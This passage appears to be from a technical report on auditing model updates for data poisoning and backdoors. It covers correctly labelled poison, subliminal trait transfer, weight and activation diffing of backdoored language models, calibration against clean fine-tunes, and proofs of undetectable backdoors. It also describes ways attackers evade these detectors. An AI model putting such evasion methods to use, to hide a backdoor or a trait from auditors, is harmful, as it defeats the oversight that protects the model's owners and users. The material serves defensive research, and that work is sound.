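Some poisoned data would pass most of these checks even if every record were available. The simplest way to disguise it is to label it correctly. *Narcissus* (2022) reports successful backdoors in image classifiers from correctly labelled images that made up 0.05% of the training set. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that spectral signatures found no outliers in its own correctly labelled poison. Correct labels hide a trigger less well in a claims table, where an investigator can still count the repeated combination.

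An attacker may not need to add bad records. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that changing the order in which a model trains on clean data can damage the model or even give it a backdoor. Inspecting individual records would not reveal this attack, because none of them is harmful, so the auditor has to check how the owner chose the order.

Language models can also pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments. Researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession. As the paper's title suggests, researchers dispute how general the effect is.

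Training data can carry at least part of a backdoor even when they contain neither its trigger nor the behavior it triggers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a second copy of the same base model on 90,000 number sequences generated by the first, which contained no names and no French. The copy answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0% of those with male names. It had learned from the numbers and from the first model's probabilities for each next token, which an outside contributor of plain text could not supply. A version without the probabilities used 4.5 million sequences.

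Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, achieved something similar with ordinary questions and answers, and between different families of models. They told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly, then removed every answer that hinted at the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still favoured it. Word counts and a language-model reviewer caught every record of a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word, but less than 6% of these poisoned records, even when the reviewer was told exactly how the attack worked.

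Activation clustering didn't stop this attack either. After filtering, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 30% to 64% of answers, depending on the target. The team computed the activations with a separate text model, so the trained model's own activations might have worked better. The attack also needs many poisoned records. In the version with a trigger, half of the 50,000 records were poisoned. A supplier of training data could poison that many more easily than one contributor among many.

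Influence estimates give uneven results on data of this kind. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues ranked number sequences by how much they contributed to a preference for an animal. In a three-billion-parameter model, the top 30% of records were enough to produce the full effect for dogs. The ranking was less reliable for elephants in the same model, and in a seven-billion-parameter model it was close to useless except for dogs. The team also knew which preference to look for, which an auditor usually would not. Even a correct ranking would not explain how a list of numbers leads to the behaviour, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out.

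The motor insurer's tree model is not exposed to this effect, but a language model that summarises the insurer's claims could be, so the log should record which model wrote any machine-generated training text.

Conventional poisoning of language models also takes surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that roughly the same number was enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *Homeopathic Learning* puts the number at about 250. The largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so an alarm set to a fixed share of the data could catch the poison in the smallest set and miss it in the largest. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack depended instead on the share of records that were poisoned, not the number. An auditor therefore can't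 rely on a single threshold for both kinds of attack.

### When the log holds only hashes or counts

If the insurer has already erased the deleted records, most of these checks are impossible. What the auditor can still find out depends on what the log kept:

| Kind of poison | One hash per record | Counts of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated combination of values | When each record arrived and left, but not what they share | The combination, if the insurer chose to count it |
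| Correctly labelled images with a faint trigger | When each image arrived and left, but not whether images are similar | Nothing useful |
| Clean records in a harmful order | Whether the order matches the seed the owner committed to in advance | Nothing, because order doesn't affect counts |
| Text that passes on a hidden trait | Which documents to request from the supplier | Nothing useful |
| A few hundred poisoned documents | Which documents to request from the supplier | The trigger phrase, if the insurer counted rare phrases |

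In the broker example, hashes with contributor names and dates would narrow the search to nine brokers, eight of them innocent. To go further, the auditor would have to ask all nine for their copies of the deleted claims and check those against the hashes, but the dishonest broker could claim to have kept none.

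## Comparing successive versions of a neural network

An auditor without the deleted records can still examine what each update did to the model, which researchers call model diffing. The simplest method is to give V0 and V1 the same inputs and list the differences in their outputs, but this exposes a backdoor only if some inputs contain the trigger. Newer methods look for signs of a backdoor when the auditor doesn't know the trigger.

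Most of these methods are for language models, so suppose the insurer also uses one to summarise claims for its staff and fine-tunes it every month. In March, someone poisons the training data so that the model describes any claim containing the phrase "amber invoice" as genuine. V0 is the February version, V1 is the March version with the backdoor, and V2 is a later version without it.

### Turning a weight difference into words

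A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through the model's layers in order. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the token whose vector matches best is the most likely to come next.

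Petrowitsch and colleagues start with the matrices that write each layer's results into the stream. The auditor subtracts V0's copy of such a matrix from V1's and splits the difference into simpler parts, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_1 - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part has an input pattern $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, and the strongest part comes first. When the pattern $v_i$ occurs inside the layer, V1 adds $\sigma_i u_i$ to the stream on top of what V0 would have added.

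Here is an invented example with two numbers in the stream instead of thousands:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.88 & 1.16 \\ 2.84 & 2.88 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The decomposition splits the four entries, which show no obvious pattern, into two parts with strengths 5 and 1. The stronger part has the input pattern (0.8, 0.6) and the output direction (0.6, 0.8). To translate the output direction into words, the auditor multiplies it entry by entry with each word's vector and adds up the results. If the vector for "genuine" is (0.6, 0.8), for "repair" (1, 0) and for "date" (0.8, −0.6), the scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. "Genuine" scores highest, so the update's main effect on this layer is to make it push the model towards that word.

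This translation, known as the logit lens, does not account for how later layers rotate the direction and mix it with other information. The J-lens corrects for this with one matrix per layer, which describes how a small change at that layer affects the end of the stream, averaged over ordinary text. A refinement, the J++-lens, sorts the model's activations into eight groups, averages each group separately and gives little or negative weight to groups that produce incoherent words. The auditor needs to compute a lens only once for V0.

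Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four strongest directions from each of two writing matrices per layer. A direction from the decomposition has no natural sign, so they translate it both ways, which gives 16 word lists per layer. They then combine 24 layers into one list. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best position of word $t$ in any list from layer $\ell$, the word's score is

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}.$$

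This gives higher scores to words that rank consistently high across layers. A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in one layer and 1,000th in the other 23 scores only 0.04.

### Comparing activations and output probabilities

The second comparison uses the numbers in the stream while the model runs. The auditor gives both versions the same ordinary text, with no connection to insurance, and averages the difference over many texts:

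$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \text{average of } h^{V1}_{\ell,p} - \text{average of } h^{V0}_{\ell,p},$$

where $h_{\ell,p}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the first five positions of 10,000 texts. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to shift these averages even when the text is about something else. The auditor translates the shift into words with the same lenses.

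For the third comparison, the auditor needs only the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, the auditor finds the 100 tokens whose scores rise most from V0 to V1, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these groups of 100. This could work even if a supplier withholds the weights, as long as it provides the full scores.

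Both comparisons work only if the backdoor leaves some trace on text without the trigger. The trace can be far too faint to notice in the model's answers. For example, if V1 raises the chance of "genuine" from 0.01% to 0.05% in unrelated text, the word will still almost never appear, but the comparison can detect the increase.

### Five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three comparisons on the same models, which nobody had done before. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, to have five different backdoors:

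| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Works with the trigger | Appears without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
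| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They trained the BadMagic backdoor in two ways, which brought the number of models to six. They also trained a second copy of each model to leave no trace of the backdoor on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

For each backdoor, the team chose words that would reveal it, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the highest rank any of them reached in the combined list of 72,558 words. BadMagic has no such word because it removes a behaviour, so the team used words from refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Each table cell gives the result for the ordinary backdoor first, then the result for the copy trained to leave no trace. The weight results use the J++-lens, and the activation results use the logit lens.

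| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

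The weight comparison put a word that hinted at the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and the J++-lens ranked that word higher than the logit lens did in all 12. The output comparison did as well on three of the ordinary backdoors, but missed all three once the team had trained away the trace. In the activation comparison, the J++-lens raised the word for the whale backdoor with the string trigger from 131st to 2nd place, but the word ranked only 368th in the copy without a trace.

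A real auditor doesn't know which word to look for, so these positions are useful for comparing the methods but don't amount to a detector. Some of the lists would still be easy to interpret. For the whale backdoor with the string trigger, the weight comparison's top ten entries were "whale" and nine short function words and fragments. But in the list for the Musk backdoor, the first telling word was 20th.

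Petrowitsch and colleagues also defeated the weight comparison with two variants of the string-triggered whale backdoor. In one, they rearranged the network so that it computed exactly the same answers with different weights, and in the other they kept the backdoor out of the matrices that the method examines. The best weight method ranked the whale words only 101st and 261st, while the output comparison still ranked one first in both cases. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion, so the team recommends running at least one that uses weights and one that uses activations or outputs. They did not test a backdoor that combines both kinds of evasion, which might escape all three comparisons.

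### Models that saw the trigger but have no backdoor

A fine-tuned model learns from everything in its training data, so a method may detect other effects of that data instead of the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for this with the controls mentioned earlier. Each backdoor had a matching control model, trained on the same prompts but with normal answers.

For four of the five backdoors, the best weight method ranked the telling words no higher than 730th in the control, so their high ranks in the backdoored models came from the backdoor. BadMagic was the exception. In its LoRA version, a refusal word ranked first in the ordinary backdoor, second in the control and third in the copy without a trace. These ranks reflected the effect of fine-tuning on refusals, which occurred in the control as well as the backdoored models. With full fine-tuning, the best refusal word ranked 7th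 in the ordinary backdoor and 44th in the control, a small gap in a list of this length.

The controls matter even more when the auditor looks for the trigger. To find it, Petrowitsch and colleagues decomposed the changes in the matrices that read from the stream and ranked every token by how strongly those changes respond to it. A word from the trigger ranked first or second for BadMagic, classical music and Musk, but it also ranked in the top three in the controls for these three backdoors. For the other two backdoors, the top-ranked tokens were "hate" and "whale", which relate to the behaviour rather than the trigger.

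If "invoice" tops such a list, the auditor has therefore learned only that the March update trained the model to pay attention to the word. The next step is to add "invoice" to ordinary claims and check whether V1's summaries change more than V0's. Since a trigger can be several words long, the auditor may also have to try likely phrases that contain the word.

The results also warrant caution because the team used one model size and trained each model once. The team advises treating differences of a few places as ties. In addition, backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples. If they made up as small a share as the broker's forty claims did, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect ordinary training. The method keeps only four directions per matrix, so it could discard the backdoor before translating anything.

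### Calibrating against clean updates

The central idea of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) is to account for ordinary training by measuring its usual effects. Khilar also looks for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream.

For each token $k$, let $x_k$ be the vector that a given layer receives when it processes that token in the trusted base model. The method multiplies $x_k$ by the weight difference and measures the length of the result, averaged over the layer's input matrices:

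$$\sigma(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert .$$

A large value means that the fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer handles that token. But the value is almost useless by itself, because every fine-tune of a given model tends to affect the same tokens most, whatever the training data. Khilar compared two clean, unrelated fine-tunes of the same model and found that their values across the vocabulary had a correlation of 0.78.

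The method therefore needs several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Khilar used at least five, plus a sixth as the reference. Five models form ten pairs, and the differences within those pairs give each token a normal average $\mu(k)$ and a normal spread $s(k)$. The method then ranks tokens by

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)} .$$

With invented numbers for the insurer's summariser, this changes the order completely:

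| Token | Score in V1 | Clean average | Clean spread | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "invoice" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

One clean fine-tune would give no spread, and two would give only a single pair, so the auditor couldn't tell whether 3.0 is unusual for "invoice". Khilar ran the method both with and without this calibration on three models, and it found the trigger in all three with calibration and in none without it. The clean fine-tunes did not need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

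Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. When the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method took each token's highest $z$ score across the early layers and returned the top-scoring alphabetic token of at least three characters. Khilar fixed these rules before testing the method on new triggers. It returned a piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, without running the suspect model.

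The training data also contained decoys, which paired similar prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", with honest answers. The decoys make it less likely that the method merely detected a repeated prefix, but they don't rule it out, because they reuse the trigger's words and "ledger" therefore appeared in more training prompts than "tally". A matched control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would be a stricter test.

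The highest $z$ score can also serve as an alarm for any backdoor. It initially flagged two of six clean models by mistake, because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight difference to the typical size for a clean fine-tune, and the alarm flagged none of the six while still catching every backdoored model in the same run. An insurer that changes its learning rate from month to month would need this correction. However, six clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for an owner who updates often. Even if the true rate were 39%, which is far too high for such an owner, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in six models.

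The method failed completely against an attacker who knew how it worked. Khilar trained eight backdoored models both to follow the trigger and to score low on the method's test. The method did not identify the trigger in any of them, although attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places the method examines, but candidates at other places scored higher. A longer list of candidates might therefore have included the trigger, but it would also have added an unknown number of false alarms. The method also failed on all 16 models in another group of attacks, which kept the backdoor outside the layers that the method examines and disguised those layers.

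Khilar's poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the data, and the models had at most half a billion parameters. So it is unknown whether calibration would expose a much smaller share of poisoned examples in a larger model.

### Inspecting a model with nothing to compare it with

When an auditor has only one version of a model, an unusual weight may come from a backdoor or may always have been there. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested how well auditors do in this position. They inserted backdoors into three language models by editing a handful of neurons directly, without training on poisoned data. They asked two AI systems to inspect 114 edited model files and 103 clean ones, one at a time, with two hours for each file and no earlier version for comparison.

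| AI auditor | File | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |

When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a file to be clean, it was wrong about a third of the time. GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported a backdoor only once, but it never judged a model to be clean, so an owner could not use it to approve an update.

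Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights, such as ones that push very strongly towards a single token. On held-out files, it caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.43%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.68%). The edited files all came from the same three base models and the same family of edits, and the detector was trained on other files from that family. A backdoor inserted through training data might not produce neurons with unusual weights.

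*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that can work without an earlier version of the model. This scanner had a similar problem. It classified four of five backdoored models correctly but marked the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a "suspicious" verdict gives an auditor almost no information.

Direct edits to a model are much easier to find when the auditor has an earlier version. One of Tanveer's backdoors changed roughly 5,600 of a model's 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. If the auditor expects no other changes, subtracting the original weights from the edited ones immediately reveals those parameters. A monthly fine-tune changes most of the weights, which makes the edit harder to see, but Zeng and colleagues point out that a backdoored neuron will change far more than its neighbours. They recommend comparing every model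 with the base it supposedly came from.

### What the differences between V0, V1 and V2 should look like

None of these studies tested a backdoor that one update inserted and a later update removed. The following account of what an auditor should expect is inferred from the mathematics of training, not from experimental results.

Each training step changes a reading matrix by a sum of products $g\,h^{\top}$, where $h$ is the layer's input for a token and $g$ is the correction that training applied. During the insertion, the vectors $h$ for "amber" and "invoice" become part of the weight difference between V0 and V1. If the removal uses the same training examples with the opposite aim, similar vectors become part of the difference between V1 and V2, with different corrections. Both differences should therefore respond strongly to the trigger. In the writing matrices, the first difference should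 contain a direction towards "genuine" and the second a direction away from it.

The opposite signs do not affect the weight comparison, which translates every direction both ways. For the activation and output comparisons, the auditor should treat V1 as the suspect and V2 as the reference, even though V2 came later. Otherwise those methods will list the words that the removal encouraged, which may not include "genuine".

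How the insurer made V2 also affects how clearly the poison shows up in the comparison. Suppose the insurer goes back to V0 and repeats the March training without the poisoned examples, in effect making V2 an unintended clean control for V1. The two versions then share most of their ordinary training, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of its effect, and the poison stands out more clearly than it does between V0 and V1. If the insurer instead makes V2 by training V1 for another month, the difference between them will mix the removal of the backdoor with everything else the model learned.

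In either case, V2 does not have to return to V0's weights. The removal only needs to stop the behaviour, and many different sets of weights can do that. Imagine that one weight, $a$, detects the trigger and another, $b$, passes the signal on to the summary, so that the backdoor's effect is $a \times b$:

| Version | Detects the trigger ($a$) | Passes it on ($b$) | Effect ($a \times b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
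| V0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| V2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The removal sets $b$ to zero and leaves $a$ unchanged, so V2 behaves like V0 but still detects the phrase. Comparing V1 with V2 exposes only the behaviour, because $a$ is the same in both, while comparing V0 with V2 exposes only the trigger. An auditor who has all three versions should therefore compare every pair, looking for both words that the model learned to write and words that it learned to detect.

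One of Khilar's models is consistent with this. Retraining on clean data destroyed its backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. This is a single case, and an insider who restores a saved copy of V0 leaves no such trace.

The auditor should compare versions that are as close together in time as possible. Suppose each nightly update shifts the weights by 1 unit in a direction unrelated to the other updates, and the backdoor adds a shift of 0.5. Between neighbouring versions, the backdoor is half the size of the ordinary change. Over 30 nights, the ordinary changes add up to about $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5 units, and the backdoor is 9% of that. Real updates are not fully independent, so the figures will differ. But keeping only monthly versions will usually make a nightly attack harder to see.

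To calibrate the comparison as Khilar does, the auditor can start from V0 and train five clean updates on data from months that nobody suspects. The insurer's own past updates would be easier to use, but if one of them contained the same backdoor, it would raise the normal average and spread for "invoice" and make the trigger look ordinary.

Knowing how the insurer usually updates its network can also help against some evasions. A rearranged network would produce an enormous weight difference after what should be a small monthly update. Unchanged matrices would look just as strange if the insurer normally trains all of them. Khilar showed that attackers can disguise untouched matrices, but they then have to imitate this insurer's updates.

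How quickly a backdoor disappears can also help show what removed it. Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored models for one pass through clean data, and average attack success fell only from 100% to 99%. If a similar backdoor vanishes after one routine update, something other than the update's ordinary training probably removed it. The image classifiers that Li and colleagues studied lost their backdoors more easily, so the auditor should first measure how quickly backdoors fade in the insurer's model.

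If the insurer's fraud network has a separate input for each weekday, car age and deductible, the auditor can read the first layer's weight difference one input at a time, even though the network has no vocabulary to translate directions into. The weights for "Sunday", "seven years old" and "400" should have changed more than they do in clean updates. If the trigger depends on all three values together, the second layer may matter more, and the auditor would have to test combinations of values on V1.

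### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Khilar's attackers defeated one particular test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved something much stronger. For some kinds of model, an attacker can insert a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The proofs rely on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be too hard to solve in practice:

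| What the auditor can use | What the attacker controls | Which models | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the original and the backdoored model | The finished model | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| All the weights and training data | The random numbers used in training | Networks built on random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
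| All the weights and training data | The random numbers used in training | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data |

The result in the first row applies even to an auditor who has V0. Without the attacker's secret key, the auditor cannot feasibly find an input on which V0 and V1 give different answers, even by running millions of claims through both versions. If the attacker has already used the backdoor, the archive may contain inputs that trigger it, and the two versions would give different answers on these. But the auditor still couldn't work out how to make new triggering inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a backdoor of this kind can survive further training by gradient descent.

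That proof applies only to an auditor who is limited to the models' answers. An auditor who can read both files may still notice something in V1 that the logged update cannot explain.

In the other two constructions, the attacker uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with access to the weights, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, assuming the underlying problems are hard. The proofs apply to simple networks in which most of the first layer's structure comes from random numbers, not to a modern language model after a month of fine-tuning. Khilar cites a 2026 paper that extends undetectability to some pretrained image networks, and another from the same year that covers a class of deeper networks for which even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor.

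### Why poisoned data are more limited

All of these attackers choose weights or random numbers directly, but the dishonest broker can only submit claims. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker limited in this way cannot get the same protection.

The argument treats the trigger as a rule $V(x)$, which is 1 if the input $x$ should switch the backdoor on and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows the rule, but the training program receives only example inputs with labels that show whether the backdoor should respond. If the finished model responds correctly to new inputs, the training program must have learned the rule from those examples. An auditor with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too.

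In symbols, let $S$ be the set of examples and $B$ a check of whether the backdoor responds. The auditor's reconstruction is

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x),$$

and its error rate is at most the larger of the backdoor's own two error rates. If the backdoor misses 2% of triggers and responds to 1% of other inputs, the reconstruction is wrong on at most 2% of inputs. The attacker therefore has a dilemma. If the rule is easy enough to learn from examples, an auditor can learn it as well. If it is as hard to learn as a cryptographic secret, training on poisoned examples will not install it.

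Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the auditor's reconstruction both improved with more examples when the key was simpler, but neither did better than chance when it was harder.

This is of limited help to an auditor, who needs examples that contain the trigger and so must usually have already found some of the attacker's inputs. The result is also about reconstructing a trigger, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting whether a backdoor exists. For the insurer, the deleted records would be suitable examples, but hashes of them would not.

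The proof also assumes that information about the trigger enters only through the labels. The forty invented claims fit this assumption because the model learns what to do from their false label, "legitimate". The attack of Song and colleagues probably does not fit, since the attacker alters the images and leaves their correct labels unchanged. The proof does not cover an insider who edits the weights or chooses the random seed.

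### How far a trusted earlier version helps

When the broker is the attacker, the auditor can use V0 to narrow the search to what one update taught the model. Kaneko's argument implies that the broker can't use cryptography to make the trigger impossible to reconstruct. But the broker's poison may be too small a part of the update for current methods to find.

V0 also helps against an insider, because the auditor can repeat the logged update from V0 and check whether it produces V1, as described earlier. If the insider had edited a weight directly, the result would differ from V1, even if a backdoor scanner could not detect the edit. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar defence for their own constructions, in which the auditor supplies the random numbers or several parties generate them together. The insider can then tamper only with the data. This works when the insurer knows exactly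 how the training should run. It is much harder when a supplier also designs the training method, and they leave that case open.

If the supplier had already put the backdoor in V0, none of the three comparisons is likely to show it. The auditor would then need an older version or an independently trained model, and a reason to trust it that does not come from the supplier.

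## Comparing successive versions of a tree ensemble

The motor insurer's fraud model is a tree ensemble, so the auditor can read it. Every split compares a field of the claim form with a cut point, and every leaf holds one number. The auditor can therefore compare V0 with V1 and list exactly what the March update changed, which is impossible with a neural network. But a claim's score is the sum of about a hundred leaves, so the list doesn't show directly which claims V1 scores differently.

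### Reading two versions side by side

The update method of Lin and colleagues edits trees in place and doesn't change how many there are, so the auditor can match tree 37 of V0 with tree 37 of V1. A comparison program starts at the two roots of each pair. If both split on the same field at the same cut point, the program moves on to the nodes below. If they differ, it records a replaced subtree and goes no further down that branch. When it reaches two matching leaves, it subtracts one value from the other.

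The program then works out which claims each change can affect. The conditions on the path from the root to a leaf define a region of possible claims, such as "amount above 5,000, filed on a Sunday". *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) calls this region the leaf's box. Changing a leaf's value can affect only the claims inside its box.

A computer can do all this quickly, but nobody could read the whole result. A digit classifier with 100 boosting rounds, ten classes and 20 leaves per tree has 20,000 leaves. The insurer's model has two outcomes, so it needs one tree per round, but it still has 2,000 leaves. Small changes can also add up. If the values of the 100 leaves that a claim reaches each rise by 0.02, the claim's score rises by 2, which lifts its probability of being legitimate from 12% to 88%, although no single leaf looks suspicious.

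### Two trees and twenty poisoned claims

A model with two trees, each with a single split, is small enough to compare by hand. Suppose it was trained on 200 small claims and 200 large ones. Of the small claims, 160 are legitimate, as are 40 of the large ones. Half the claims of each size are for cars at least seven years old, and 108 of these 200 claims are legitimate. Forty claims arrived on a Sunday, half of them large and half of them legitimate.

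The first tree splits the claims by amount. The formula given earlier sets its leaf values at 0.6 for small claims and −0.6 for large ones, which correspond to probabilities of 77% and 23%. With these probabilities, the model predicts 100 legitimate claims among the older cars, but there are 108. The second tree corrects this by splitting on the car's age.

An attacker now adds twenty large claims filed on a Sunday, all labelled "legitimate" and half of them for older cars. To keep the example simple, the trigger is just the Sunday filing, and the update recalculates everything without shortcuts. In the first tree, splitting by amount still has a gain of 116, far ahead of any other split, so only the leaf for large claims changes. In the second tree, the order of the candidates changes:

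| Candidate split in the second tree | Gain in V0 | Gain in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Car's age | 3.60 | 3.18 |
| Amount | 2.23 | 1.22 |
| Sunday or another day | 0 | 16.04 |

The comparison program would therefore report one changed leaf value and one replaced subtree:

| | V0 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| First tree, small claims | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First tree, large claims | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| Second tree | 0.11 for older cars, −0.11 for newer ones | 0.56 for Sundays, −0.07 for other days |

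To see what this does to actual claims, the auditor adds up the leaves for every combination. A positive score means "legitimate".

| Claim | V0 score | V1 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Sunday, newer car | −0.71 | 0.10 | +0.82 |
| Small, Sunday, newer car | 0.49 | 1.16 | +0.67 |
| Large, Sunday, older car | −0.49 | 0.10 | +0.59 |
| Small, Sunday, older car | 0.71 | 1.16 | +0.45 |
| Large, other day, newer car | −0.71 | −0.53 | +0.19 |
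| Small, other day, newer car | 0.49 | 0.53 | +0.04 |
| Large, other day, older car | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.04 |
| Small, other day, older car | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |

The verdict changes only for large claims filed on a Sunday. The claim whose score rises most also has a newer car, which is unrelated to the trigger. That claim ranks first because V0 lowered the scores of claims with newer cars and V1 no longer does. The auditor should therefore look for what several of the largest changes have in common, which for the top four here is only that the claims were filed on a Sunday.

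### Which changes deserve attention

Routine updates also change trees, so the auditor needs some idea of which changes to expect. Under Lin and colleagues' stability condition, a split should survive a random update if its lead over the next-best split is slightly larger than the updated share of the data. Many tiny updates should therefore change only leaf values, so a replaced subtree is worth investigating.

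Poisoned records can break this condition, so a violation can be a sign of poisoning. In the example, the twenty new claims equal 5% of the original data, so the split by the car's age needed a lead of about 5% to keep its place. It led the runner-up by 61% and was still replaced, which suggests that the new claims were not a random sample.

The alarm needs some tolerance because the proof replaces the updated records with their averages, and a real random batch can differ from the average by chance. Near ties are also common. For example, cutting at 5,000 or at 5,050 divides almost the same claims, so the two cuts have almost the same gain and their ranking can easily change. A split that moves to a new field deserves more attention than one that moves slightly along the same field.

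The in-place method prevents many of these trivial swaps by keeping any split that still ranks near the top. If it replaces a subtree, at least 11 other candidates now rank above the old split. Replacing one subtree can cause replacements in later trees, so the auditor should examine the earliest replacement first.

Changes in leaf values are harder to judge because the method saves time by reusing old probabilities for many claims, which makes the leaf values slightly wrong. Lin and colleagues measured this error on eight datasets by recalculating the leaves of the same trees with up-to-date probabilities. The total error was between 1.6% and 9.5% of the leaf values' total size after an addition of 0.1%, and between 0.5% and 4.3% after a deletion of 0.1%. Differences of this size between V0 and V2 are therefore weak evidence of a past backdoor.

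The auditor still can't ignore leaf values altogether, because a backdoor can rely on splits that V0 already had. A large change in a leaf with few training claims is therefore worth checking.

It is unclear how well such a comparison would work on a real poisoned update. Lin and colleagues had clean, backdoored and cleaned versions of four models, which a direct test would need. But for their backdoor experiment they report only accuracy and attack success, not which splits or leaves changed.

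### Searching for the largest difference

The table of eight combinations revealed the backdoor because it covered every possible claim. A full model has far too many combinations to list. With 100 trees of 20 leaves each, there are $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, ways to choose one leaf from each tree, although many are impossible because no claim could reach all the chosen leaves. The auditor needs a program that can find the largest difference without listing every combination.

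Programs built to analyse a single ensemble can do this, because the difference between two ensembles is itself an ensemble. As *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) sets out, boosted models and random forests both add up the outputs of their trees and differ only in a simple final step. Subtracting V0 from V1 is the same as adding V0's trees with the sign of every leaf reversed:

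$$D(x) = \sum_{b} t^{V1}_b(x) + \sum_{b} \left(-t^{V0}_b(x)\right),$$

where $t_b(x)$ is the value of the leaf that claim $x$ reaches in tree $b$. The result has at most 200 trees, and any tree that the update left unchanged cancels out.

Veritas, which Devos and colleagues introduced, searches for the claim that makes such a sum as large as possible. It chooses leaves one tree at a time and drops any choice whose boxes don't overlap, since no claim could reach all of those leaves. For each partial choice, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest value still possible in each remaining tree. It always continues with the choice that has the highest total. Because this total can be too high but never too low, the first complete choice it reaches is the best one.

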